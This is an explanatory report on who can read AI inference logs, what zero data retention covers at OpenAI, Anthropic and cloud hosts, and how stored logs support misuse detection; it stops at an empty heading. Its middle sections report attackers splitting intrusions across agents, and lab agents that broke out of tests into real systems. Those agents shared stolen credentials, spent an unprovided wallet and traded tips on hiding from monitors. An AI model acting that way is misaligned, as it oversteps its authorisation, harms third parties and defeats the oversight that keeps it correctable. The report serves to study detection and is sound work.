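# Who can read AI inference logs, and what that means for detecting misuse

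## What an inference log contains and who handles it

Companies that run AI models want to keep records of customers' requests and the models' responses, because some misuse shows up only when software compares many requests. But they have promised many of their business customers by contract not to keep these records.

An inference log is a stored record of a prompt, of the model's output, or of data derived from either. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises by contract not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request, subject to listed exceptions. By August 2026, Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to look for misuse and still offer ZDR, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention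 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's existing checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers cover only one interaction at a time, while harmful intent often becomes clear only across several. It proposes cross-request detection, which compares requests over time or across accounts. This would run on a customer-held log, which is kept in storage or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI would receive a safety signal, a short alert with a category and a severity but none of the underlying text.

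### What a provider can store

As of December 2026, OpenAI describes two kinds of stored data for its API, the interface through which customers' software calls its models. The first is the abuse monitoring log, which OpenAI uses to detect breaches of its usage rules. It may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, which are scores that a separate program gives a text for signs of misuse. The second is application state, the content that a product feature needs to work, such as a saved thread, an uploaded file or a batch job. A customer can negotiate to keep its content out of the abuse monitoring log and still have a lot of content stored on OpenAI's servers as application state, because an uploaded file stays there until someone deletes it or it expires.

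Providers keep metadata alongside the content. OpenAI calls it system data and includes account details, profiles of end users, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. Metadata also includes network details. ElectronHub, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, promises not to log prompts but does log the IP address, API key and route of each request. The line between content and metadata is not always clear. A customer who wants answers in a fixed format supplies a schema, a template that names the fields, and OpenAI counts that schema as system data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells health-care customers to keep patient details out of schemas, because Anthropic caches schemas separately from messages and without the same protections.

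A chat log mostly contains what a person chose to type, but the log of an agent, a program that lets a model act through tools, also contains a lot of material that nobody typed. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, carries out whatever tool call the model makes (such as opening a file or running a command), and sends back the result for another round. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a coding agent's run as an execution trace, a sequence of model output, tool calls, command results, code changes, and further reasoning over the new state. A record of that trace contains the documents the agent opened, the actions it took, and any passwords in the files it read.

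Real agent traffic carries passwords and other secrets, so a log of it would too. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) set up weakly configured decoy relays and watched the traffic that arrived. They collected 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 401 of those sessions the agent could already act without step-by-step approval. People who send their work through an unsecured relay are not typical of, say, a bank's staff, so the ratio of credentials to sessions doesn't generalize to companies.

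### Five promises that are easy to confuse

A provider can make separate promises about processing, storage, automated review, human review and training. A written promise about one does not usually cover the others.

Engineers use "processing" to mean computing an answer from the text. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it more broadly, to include storage, consultation and even erasure (*CHAPTER I*, as published by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority). As of December 2026, OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many others, offers customers on its business plans processing inside the EU. The offer covers only where processing happens, so a company inside the EU may still store the prompt.

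Storage means keeping a copy after the answer is sent. Customers who have been promised no storage still get automated review, in which software scans prompts and outputs for signs of misuse and no person sees them. For example, Anthropic does not store the inputs and outputs of zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers except to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers for all of these customers.

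Automated review can lead to human review. OpenRouter screens all requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including zero data retention (ZDR) traffic, and may retain flagged content so that people can examine and report it.

Human review means a person reading prompts or outputs, usually after software has flagged them. A provider can promise no human review and still store everything. Under its Private Retention arrangement, OpenAI keeps customers' content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages, but bars people from reading the content unless the law requires otherwise.

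Training means using the text to improve a model. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 1, 2023, but it still writes abuse monitoring logs by default. A provider that says it does not train on a customer's data may therefore still have that data.

Within its scope, a no-storage promise also limits human review and training, because a provider can't later show reviewers or train on data it hasn't stored. This is the only real dependency among the five promises, since none of the others limits storage.

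Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built several of these distinctions into a setting for Bedrock, its model service. *Data retention*, the AWS page on the setting, describes four modes. The lowest allows no durable storage. The next lets AWS retain text for safety purposes if the model requires it, and the third also lets AWS staff read the text. A fourth, older mode permits AWS to share text with the model's developer, although AWS does not do so today. The setting is only an upper limit on what the customer will accept, so AWS stores nothing for a model that needs no retention, even if the customer has permitted human review.

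### One request from a bank's coding agent

Suppose a developer at a bank asks a coding agent why a payments test keeps failing. The agent is the customer application, where the chain begins. It opens the test, the payments module and a configuration file that happens to contain a database password. It puts all of this in a request with the question, the bank's standing instructions and the list of tools.

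The bank's own systems can also hold copies. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company's agent Claude Code by default stores session transcripts in plain text on the developer's machine. The bank's administrators can also have Claude Code export a running record to the bank's logging system. Anthropic redacts prompts and tool content from that record by default, but a few settings restore them.

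The bank has pointed its agent at a router, a service that takes requests through one interface and forwards them to one of many companies running models. A reseller, which passes customers' requests to models that it runs itself or has bought access to, is in the same position. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The router ends the encrypted connection that the request arrived on, checks the bank's key, picks one of its own accounts with an upstream company, attaches the credential for that account, and opens a second encrypted connection. Between the two connections, the whole request, including the database password, exists inside the router as plain text, and so does the answer on its way back.

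Even if a router's operator keeps no log, an intruder with access to the router can read requests and responses as they pass through. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

The router sends the request to a cloud host, a company that runs a developer's model or sells access to it. In this example, the host is AWS, whose Bedrock service runs one of Anthropic's Claude models. The text may never reach the model developer. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that developers cannot access the accounts in which AWS deploys their models.

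However, the bank could buy the same model through the same cloud company, but as a different product, and a different company would be able to read its logs. As of December 2026, Anthropic lists itself as the party handling the data on Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry, and the "Anthropic managed" version of its models on Google Cloud. It lists the cloud company for Amazon Bedrock and the "Google managed" version.

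The model answers with a tool call, such as a command to rerun the test with more detail. The call goes back through the host and the router to the agent, which runs the command and sends the new output to the model by the same route. Some calls also go elsewhere, such as to a search engine or a remote server that offers a tool. OpenAI warns that data sent to such a server is subject to the retention policy of the company that runs it.

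In the GDPR's definitions, as CNPD gives them, a controller determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank would normally be the controller for its customers' records, and the company running the model would be its processor. A subprocessor is a company that a processor hires to handle the data. Cloudflare, a network company, is one of OpenAI's subprocessors. OpenAI uses Cloudflare's service to decrypt traffic within the region when requests go to its US and EU regional addresses.

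The middle column below is about technical ability. Contracts limit what each party may do with it.

| Step | Who can read the text as it passes | Who else may reach a stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's coding agent | The agent's software and the developer using it | The bank's administrators; an intruder on the laptop or in the bank's logging system; a court with power over the bank |
| Router | The router's operator, and anyone who has slipped code into the router | Administrators of the bank's account, if logging is on; subprocessors and contractors; an intruder; a court |
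| Cloud host | The host's software that decrypts the request and runs the model | The host's own reviewers, where the model's terms call for them; subprocessors and contractors; an intruder; a court |
| Model developer | The developer's software and any subprocessor that decrypts traffic for it, but only if the request goes to a service the developer runs | The developer's authorised reviewers; contractors; the bank's administrators, where the product lets them export transcripts; an intruder; a court |
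| Outside tool or search service | That service's operator | Anyone its operator admits, plus an intruder or a court |

One program can offer several such chains. Zed's *AI Privacy* lists several options for the Zed code editor: models that Zed hosts, the user's own provider keys, gateways, outside agents and local models. A different set of companies handles the request in each case.

### Why encryption does not hide the text from the provider

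Providers commonly offer encryption in transit, which protects a request from someone tapping the line between two machines, and encryption at rest, which protects a stored copy from someone who steals the disk. Neither hides the text from the software that runs the model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a large model in a data centre needs unencrypted access to the user's request, and that this rules out end-to-end encryption, which some messaging services use to prevent even the operator from reading messages.

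Customer-held keys can keep a provider's staff from reading a stored log, but the provider's software must still unlock the log to search it for misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, criticizes both companies' plans of August 2026 on the grounds that hiding text from staff is different from hiding it from systems.

Hardware can limit who is able to read a request. Xie and colleagues built a router that handles plain text only inside an enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. The agent's side checks the enclave's code before it sends anything. The router's operator learns the size and timing of a request but not its content, though the company running the model still receives all of it.

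### How much "zero" covers

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses at rest after returning the answer. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* words its definition more strictly, as no storage "for any period of time", but OpenRouter does not count a prompt cached in a provider's memory as retained. OpenAI may keep an encrypted numerical form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran it, to avoid processing the same text again if it is resent.

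The exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) weaken it more than the caches do. Some come from law, such as OpenAI's duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material, for which it retains flagged images even under ZDR. Others depend on what the customer sends, since Anthropic may keep text that its automated safety systems flag. Others depend on the model. Anthropic applies extra data-handling rules, including 30-day retention by default, to models with certain capabilities, which it calls Covered Models.

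The exception for features that need storage matters most for agents. As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude the agents they host from ZDR. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* excludes its hosted agents too. A bank that runs its coding agent on its own machines and calls only the plain messaging interface can keep ZDR. If it moves the agent to the provider's servers, it loses ZDR for the logs that contain the most information. The bank may not get an error message when it does this, because Anthropic does not block such features for ZDR customers and treats using one as a choice to give up ZDR for that data.

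The person whose text is logged may have no say in how long it is kept. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in the state, points out that when a lawyer uses an application built on a developer's API, the application's provider, not the lawyer, controls the retention setting.

A customer can avoid these contracts by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. If the bank does this, no provider holds a log, and the bank decides what its own server records. No outside company can then read the prompts or search them for misuse. But many people use these models through someone else's servers. Fu and colleagues report that in some weeks open-weight models made up nearly 30% of usage on OpenRouter, where requests still pass through a router and a host.

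## Misuse and agent incidents found in stored logs

Providers screen each request as it arrives, including requests from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so the case for storing prompts and answers depends on misuse that this screening misses. Stored logs let a provider connect requests that look harmless individually and search old activity for misuse it had no reason to look for earlier.

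### Why a single request may not be enough

The simplest case is a user who keeps rewording a refused request. A provider can learn little from one refusal, because ordinary users phrase things badly and some have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. But a user who sends thirty versions of the same refused question in an afternoon appears to be looking for wording that will get through. Software that checks only the latest request can't take the earlier ones into account.

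People can also split a task into parts that each look routine. Security staff routinely check which services a network exposes and test whether a password still works, but the same sequence of steps is a break-in when the target company has not agreed to it.

Someone misusing a model can split the work across several accounts so that none does enough to stand out. To detect this, the provider has to compare accounts as well as requests. Thieves may also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that customers' software uses to identify its account. Each of the thief's requests may look ordinary, but the account's behaviour changes, as when a shop's customer-service bot starts writing network software at three in the morning.

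Detecting these patterns requires different records. A provider can notice a change in an account's volume, hours or network addresses from metadata, which a promise about prompts and outputs does not cover. It can count alerts per account from its safety classifier results, which Anthropic keeps even for ZDR customers. Split tasks are the hardest to find without the text, because classifiers that judge every part harmless produce no alerts to count.

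### Why someone has to review the alerts

Suppose that 10 requests in a million are malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, it will catch about 10 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 innocent ones. Only about 1% of its alerts will be correct, even though it classifies about 99.9% of requests correctly.

If every request came from a different account, automatically closing each flagged account would cut off about a hundred honest customers for each malicious one. So someone has to check the alerts. At five minutes each, 1,010 alerts would take 84 hours, and the reviewer would need access to the text of the flagged requests. Improving the detector's catch rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct. For even half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold,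 to 0.001%.

A provider can also cut false alarms by comparing requests from the same account. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account sends all 10 malicious requests. An innocent account will trigger 0.1 false alarms on average. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least four alerts, it will almost certainly catch the malicious account, and it will investigate an innocent one about once in every 27 million requests. The provider only has to count each account's alerts, so it doesn't need to store any prompts.

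However, this calculation assumes that false alarms fall at random, and in practice they cluster. A security firm that companies hire to test their defences would set off a cyberattack detector all day. The provider can tell from the count which account to look at, but someone still has to find out whether it belongs to an attacker or a security firm.

### Attackers using customer accounts

Attackers have exploited this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company attributes to the Chinese state, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their own software, which ran outside the model, split each attack into small jobs that "appeared legitimate when evaluated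 in isolation", gave these to separate Claude agents, and kept track of the overall attack.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says the sustained nature of the attack triggered the detection. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. It also does not say which record triggered the detection, or whether any of the accounts had ZDR.

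ZDR would probably not have hidden the campaign completely, because a provider can count requests and measure their length without storing their text. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, the operators' system made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. The amount of data going in was also out of proportion to the text coming out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material.

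But Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and that it sorted one company's stolen data by intelligence value. With only request counts, Anthropic's staff could hardly have learned these details and would have struggled to identify and warn the victims. In this case, ZDR might have hindered the investigation more than the initial detection.

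The operation against roughly fifty organisations appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic traces it to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who probably live in Changsha. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. A lead agent divided the work among many others that ran in parallel. Between sessions, the operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so each session could resume where the last had stopped.

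Anthropic describes the order in which agents in this operation made thousands of tool calls and what one workflow produced over a month, so its investigators evidently had a long run of records. It does not say what record exposed the operation, when it began, how long it went unnoticed or whether the accounts had ZDR.

The operators' saved notes complicate the argument for comparing requests. A model receives such notes only if the agent's program sends them, so a single request could contain both the target list and the stolen passwords. Software that screened only that request would have a fair chance of catching it. The 2025 campaign would have been harder to catch by screening single requests, because the attackers kept the overall plan in their own software.

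The September report also covers attackers who used other people's accounts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys and mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic says the attackers took the keys from its customers' systems and did not compromise its own.

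If someone stole a ZDR customer's key, that customer's retention terms would presumably apply to the thief's requests. The provider would then hold no text from the attack unless its software flagged some, and the customer might not know there was anything to look for. Anthropic does not say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to ZDR customers, or how it noticed the thefts.

### Agents that left the labs' own tests

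An agent can also break into a system without being asked. The best-documented cases come from AI companies' own training and testing, where the company runs the agent and keeps the log.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and, after going through 141,006 test runs, had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April.

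In each test, a model had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public software registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
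- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The incidents were discovered only because Anthropic had stored the transcripts. From the models' written reasoning in those transcripts, Anthropic could also see that Opus 4.7 had recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and had continued.

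No customer's ZDR terms applied to these transcripts. The incidents are also weak evidence of what a customer's agent would do, because Anthropic had switched off its usual protections to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped to find the problem sooner.

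OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach from a different kind of record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 flagged unusual use of credentials for an internal store of software packages. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert.

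OpenAI then used stored test runs to piece together what had happened. Since May, agents working on separate tasks had been leaving each other messages in the software store. By July they were sharing stolen credentials there and dividing up the work. Comparing many runs ought to expose this kind of joint activity, but some runs were alarming by themselves. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the group was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

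OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running on these tests. OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate may be too favourable. The estimate also applies to live monitoring, which does not require a provider to keep text for weeks.

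OpenAI also had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the message board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of these warnings. Keeping logs longer would not have helped here, because the company already had the warnings.

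In mid-August 2026, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that one of its models had gained unauthorised access on June 18 to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports the government's finding that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a timeline drawn from OpenAI's statement and press reports.

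By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model being tested on June 26 found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. A second model that graded its work did not consistently mark this as a problem.

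OpenAI published six of the cases together on September 16 and said all six had occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. They therefore don't show whether ZDR would hide a customer's runaway agent either.

How long companies keep logs affects what this kind of search can find. OpenAI found the Medicare access about eight weeks after it happened, and the wallet payment at least nine weeks after. Anthropic's earliest incident was at least twelve weeks old when it was found. If the companies had deleted these records after 30 days, the period Anthropic sets for customers of its most capable models, the searches would have found nothing unless someone had already set the records aside.

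Other people's records can also expose an agent. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki. The agents had used its pages for about two months to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone could see the edits, so the researchers did not need OpenAI's logs.

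| Incident | What revealed it | Time until discovery | Whose activity the log recorded | Would ZDR have hidden it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Sustained activity; Anthropic does not name the record | Not stated | Customer accounts that the attackers used | Not stated; probably the text, but not the volume of requests |
| Operation against about 50 organisations | Not stated | Not stated | Customer accounts that the attackers used | Not stated |
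| Claude models in three organisations' systems | Search of stored test transcripts | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | The lab's own | ZDR did not apply |
| Hugging Face breach | Security alert about credentials | About a week | The lab's own | ZDR did not apply |
| Medicare portal | Review of earlier training and evaluation activity | About 8 weeks | The lab's own | ZDR did not apply |

### What storage adds to screening each request

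ZDR is a promise to customers, so the first two incidents in the table matter most for judging how much it hinders misuse detection. Anthropic has not published the relevant details of either. The lab incidents are much better documented, but they mainly support keeping logs of a company's own tests, which no customer contract prevents.

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in how the question is settled. The same is true of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. Many of those documents give very little information about what happened.

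Outside researchers have had some access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face breach, and they published 91 pages on it. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period excludes the warnings in May and June. Anthropic has been arranging for METR to review its three incidents with access to all the transcripts.

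In reply, providers point to attacks that span several requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the company's new monitoring system for ZDR customers, gives the operation against roughly 50 organisations as an example. The example shows that attackers do split their work across requests. But Anthropic has not said how it found the operation, so the example does not show that screening each request had failed or that comparing requests caught the attackers.

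Anthropic's two threat reports and Pogorelec's article give no figure for how much misuse the companies would miss without stored logs. The September report also offers little evidence about Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because only one of its misuse cases involved either model. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another.

A provider could measure the benefit on accounts whose logs it does keep. It would mix records of known attacks with ordinary traffic, then run them first through software that checks each request alone and then through software that also compares requests. The provider could then see how many more attacks the second method caught, how much sooner it caught them, and how many more innocent customers it flagged. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning came from a similar exercise on its own test runs, though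 that exercise tested live monitoring.

Such a test would still leave out attacks that nobody has detected. These are especially hard to count among ZDR customers, because the provider can't search deleted text for attacks its software missed.

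## OpenAI's business terms: 30-day logs by default, zero retention by approval

According to its developer documentation of November 23, 2026, OpenAI by default writes abuse monitoring logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, so businesses do not get zero data retention (ZDR) automatically. A customer needs OpenAI's approval to keep its prompts and responses out of those logs.

### The default log

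The 30-day limit does not apply to every endpoint (an address in the API that handles one kind of request). OpenAI keeps no abuse monitoring log for audio transcription, audio translation or its moderation service. For the endpoint that stores whole conversations, the log lasts until the conversation is deleted.

OpenAI can also keep log entries for longer than 30 days on two grounds, the first of which is a legal requirement. When The New York Times asked a court to make OpenAI keep all user content, OpenAI told API customers that this affected them unless they used ZDR endpoints.

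The second ground is that longer storage is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". OpenAI decides what is necessary and sets no maximum period. But the exception mostly helps with misuse that OpenAI suspects within the first 30 days.

A similar exception applies when a customer leaves. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI has 30 days to delete a former customer's content, but it may keep "Abusive Customer Content" if doing so is legally required or reasonably necessary to prevent harm. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version dated December 1, 2025, so the wording may have changed.

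OpenAI does not say in the documentation which of its staff may open the default log. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, a small group of authorised employees may see business customers' conversations for specific reasons. A model wrote that summary and nobody checked it, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI has promised.

### Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR

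Approved customers can choose between two controls, Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR. Both keep prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring log on every endpoint, with rare exceptions for images and files. ZDR also turns off optional storage of application state on OpenAI's two main text endpoints, Chat Completions and Responses, while customers under Modified Abuse Monitoring can still use every feature that stores content.

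This makes a big difference on Responses, where OpenAI keeps response data for at least 30 days as application state unless the customer's software sets the "store" parameter to false. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI could therefore still hold a customer's responses for as long as it would have kept the default log. For ZDR customers, OpenAI treats "store" as false even if a developer sets it to true.

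OpenAI does not publish full criteria for approval. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says the controls are available to "qualifying organizations", and ConductAtlas reports that customers also need a qualifying use case. A company applies through OpenAI's sales team and must accept additional requirements. It also becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of it. OpenAI has less text from these customers to search, so it relies more on them to catch misuse.

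A company that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States needs approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, although in Europe OpenAI also accepts two other arrangements, described below. A European company that says OpenAI has approved its retention controls may therefore have only Modified Abuse Monitoring.

After approval, an administrator still has to choose a control, either for the whole organisation or for each project. The administrator can set a project to "None", which restores its default log. A company can therefore have ZDR for its customer-service bot and 30-day logs for another team's experiment.

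### Which features are eligible

ZDR customers can still use ineligible endpoints, but OpenAI may then store application state. The table shows the main endpoints as of November 23, 2026. The two middle columns give the retention periods for a customer without either control.

| Feature | Abuse monitoring log | Application state | Eligible for ZDR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 days | At least 30 days, unless "store" is false | Yes; OpenAI forces "store" to false |
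| Chat Completions | 30 days | None, apart from audio output (1 hour) and caches | Yes; OpenAI forces "store" to false |
| Embeddings (numerical forms of text, used for search) | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Audio transcription and translation | None | None | Yes |
| Image generation and editing | 30 days | None | Yes, with listed models |
| Live voice sessions | 30 days | None, or 30 days if the customer stores recordings | Yes, but without stored recordings |
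| Conversations | Until deletion | Until deletion | No |
| Files | 30 days | Until deletion or expiry | No |
| Vector stores (searchable indexes of files) | 30 days | Until deletion, plus 30 days | No |
| Batch jobs | 30 days | Until deletion | No |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a customer's examples) | 30 days | Until deletion | No |
| Hosted agents | 30 days | Until deletion | No |

Eligible endpoints can also store some content briefly. The Responses endpoint lets a customer run a long task in the background and collect the answer later. To allow this, OpenAI writes the response to disk for about 10 minutes, and it lists no exemption for ZDR customers.

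OpenAI keeps this list on a web page that it can edit at any time. A feature that is eligible when a customer signs may later become ineligible, unless the customer's ZDR amendment locks the list.

### An insurer with ZDR and 50,000 stored files

Suppose OpenAI approves an insurer for ZDR, and the insurer's administrator switches it on for the whole organisation. One of the insurer's teams builds an assistant that answers questions about claims. Every working day, the team uploads 200 claim files through the Files endpoint and adds them to a vector store so the model can search them. Employees ask questions through the Responses endpoint.

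OpenAI keeps the files and the index because Files and vector stores are not eligible for ZDR. It does not keep the questions and answers. If the team sets no expiry date and deletes nothing, after 250 working days OpenAI will be storing 50,000 claim files, some with medical reports and bank details, while the insurer's managers may believe that it stores nothing.

OpenAI would probably not be in breach of contract. Its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025), in force since January 1, 2026, treats what a customer does through OpenAI's settings and tools as the customer's instructions, and makes the customer responsible for choices such as retention periods and deletion. On this reading, the insurer's upload of each file was an instruction to store it.

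The team could set an expiry date for each file and delete the index when it is no longer needed, though OpenAI would keep the index for another 30 days. Or it could include the relevant document in each request to Responses, which accepts files and is eligible for ZDR. It would have to resend the document with every question, and the model could no longer search all 50,000 files.

The insurer could also encrypt its application state with its own keys. OpenAI supports this for many features, but would still store the files.

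Suppose the assistant also looks up repair prices through a tool that another company runs on its own server. The model writes a query, which might include a claimant's name and number plate, and OpenAI sends it to that server, where the tool company's retention policy applies. When a customer connects another company's app to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise disclaim responsibility for data the app has received. The insurer would need a separate no-storage promise from the tool company.

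By contrast, OpenAI accepts liability for the subprocessors that it hires itself.

Customers who handle patient data under US health privacy law can use OpenAI's web search only in a mode that does not access the live internet, and only from a project with zero data retention (ZDR).

### What OpenAI still checks and keeps

Automated systems still screen each request from a ZDR customer. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal indicating the type of activity. Private Safety Processing, the cross-request system that OpenAI previewed in August, began reaching API customers on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

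OpenAI may also keep the results of this screening, because ZDR removes only customer content from the abuse monitoring log, and OpenAI counts classifier outputs as metadata. OpenAI does not say whether it keeps these results for ZDR customers, or for how long.

The clearest exception to ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring is for child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must legally report. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If its classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review.

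OpenAI stores the images its classifier flags as possible abuse, and a reviewer then decides which to report, so it keeps more images than it has to report. For example, a children's hospital with ZDR might send clinical photographs to a model that helps assess injuries. If the classifier wrongly flags one, someone at OpenAI may look at it. OpenAI's documentation gives neither a false alarm rate for the classifier nor a retention period for flagged images.

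### When OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a model

OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It does not name any models or specify a notice period in this clause. A bank with ZDR could therefore have to accept some storage to use the next model.

A customer who loses ZDR in this way moves to one of two arrangements. The first is Private Retention, the encrypted storage that OpenAI's staff normally may not read. In a note on one endpoint, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. It does not say what would justify moving a customer to Private Retention.

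Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep only the content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, but its staff may read that content. OpenAI can impose this arrangement only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A company that cares most about how much OpenAI stores might prefer Safety Retention, while a law firm might prefer Private Retention because a false alarm would not expose a client's documents to a reviewer.

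Some models have smaller conditions of their own on the 24-hour prompt cache. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, customers can't keep the cache only in memory. For GPT-5.6 and later models, customers can set a minimum cache lifetime but can't lower the 24-hour maximum.

### What "zero" covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) means that OpenAI does not keep its own copies of prompts and responses after it has processed a request. It applies if the request goes to an eligible endpoint, comes from a project with ZDR switched on, and uses a model that OpenAI has not withdrawn from ZDR for that customer. Even then, OpenAI may keep temporary copies for up to 24 hours, and it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for longer.

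The zero data retention (ZDR) promise does not cover account and usage data, files that the customer stores with OpenAI, or anything that the model sends to another company's tool. Whether it covers classifier results is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that people who use ChatGPT on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans have never had ZDR.

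## Cloud hosts: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR) covers only what a company buys from OpenAI. If the company calls the same model through Google Cloud, it needs a separate approval, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Until it gets one, Google keeps logs of the company's prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

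Each cloud host decides what to store and which of its employees may read it, and a model developer can attach conditions to its own models. Who can read a prompt can depend on where the customer bought access, even when the model is the same. Amazon and Google both changed their rules at least twice between May and November 2026, so a contract review from that summer may already be out of date.

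### Microsoft's review of the models it sells directly

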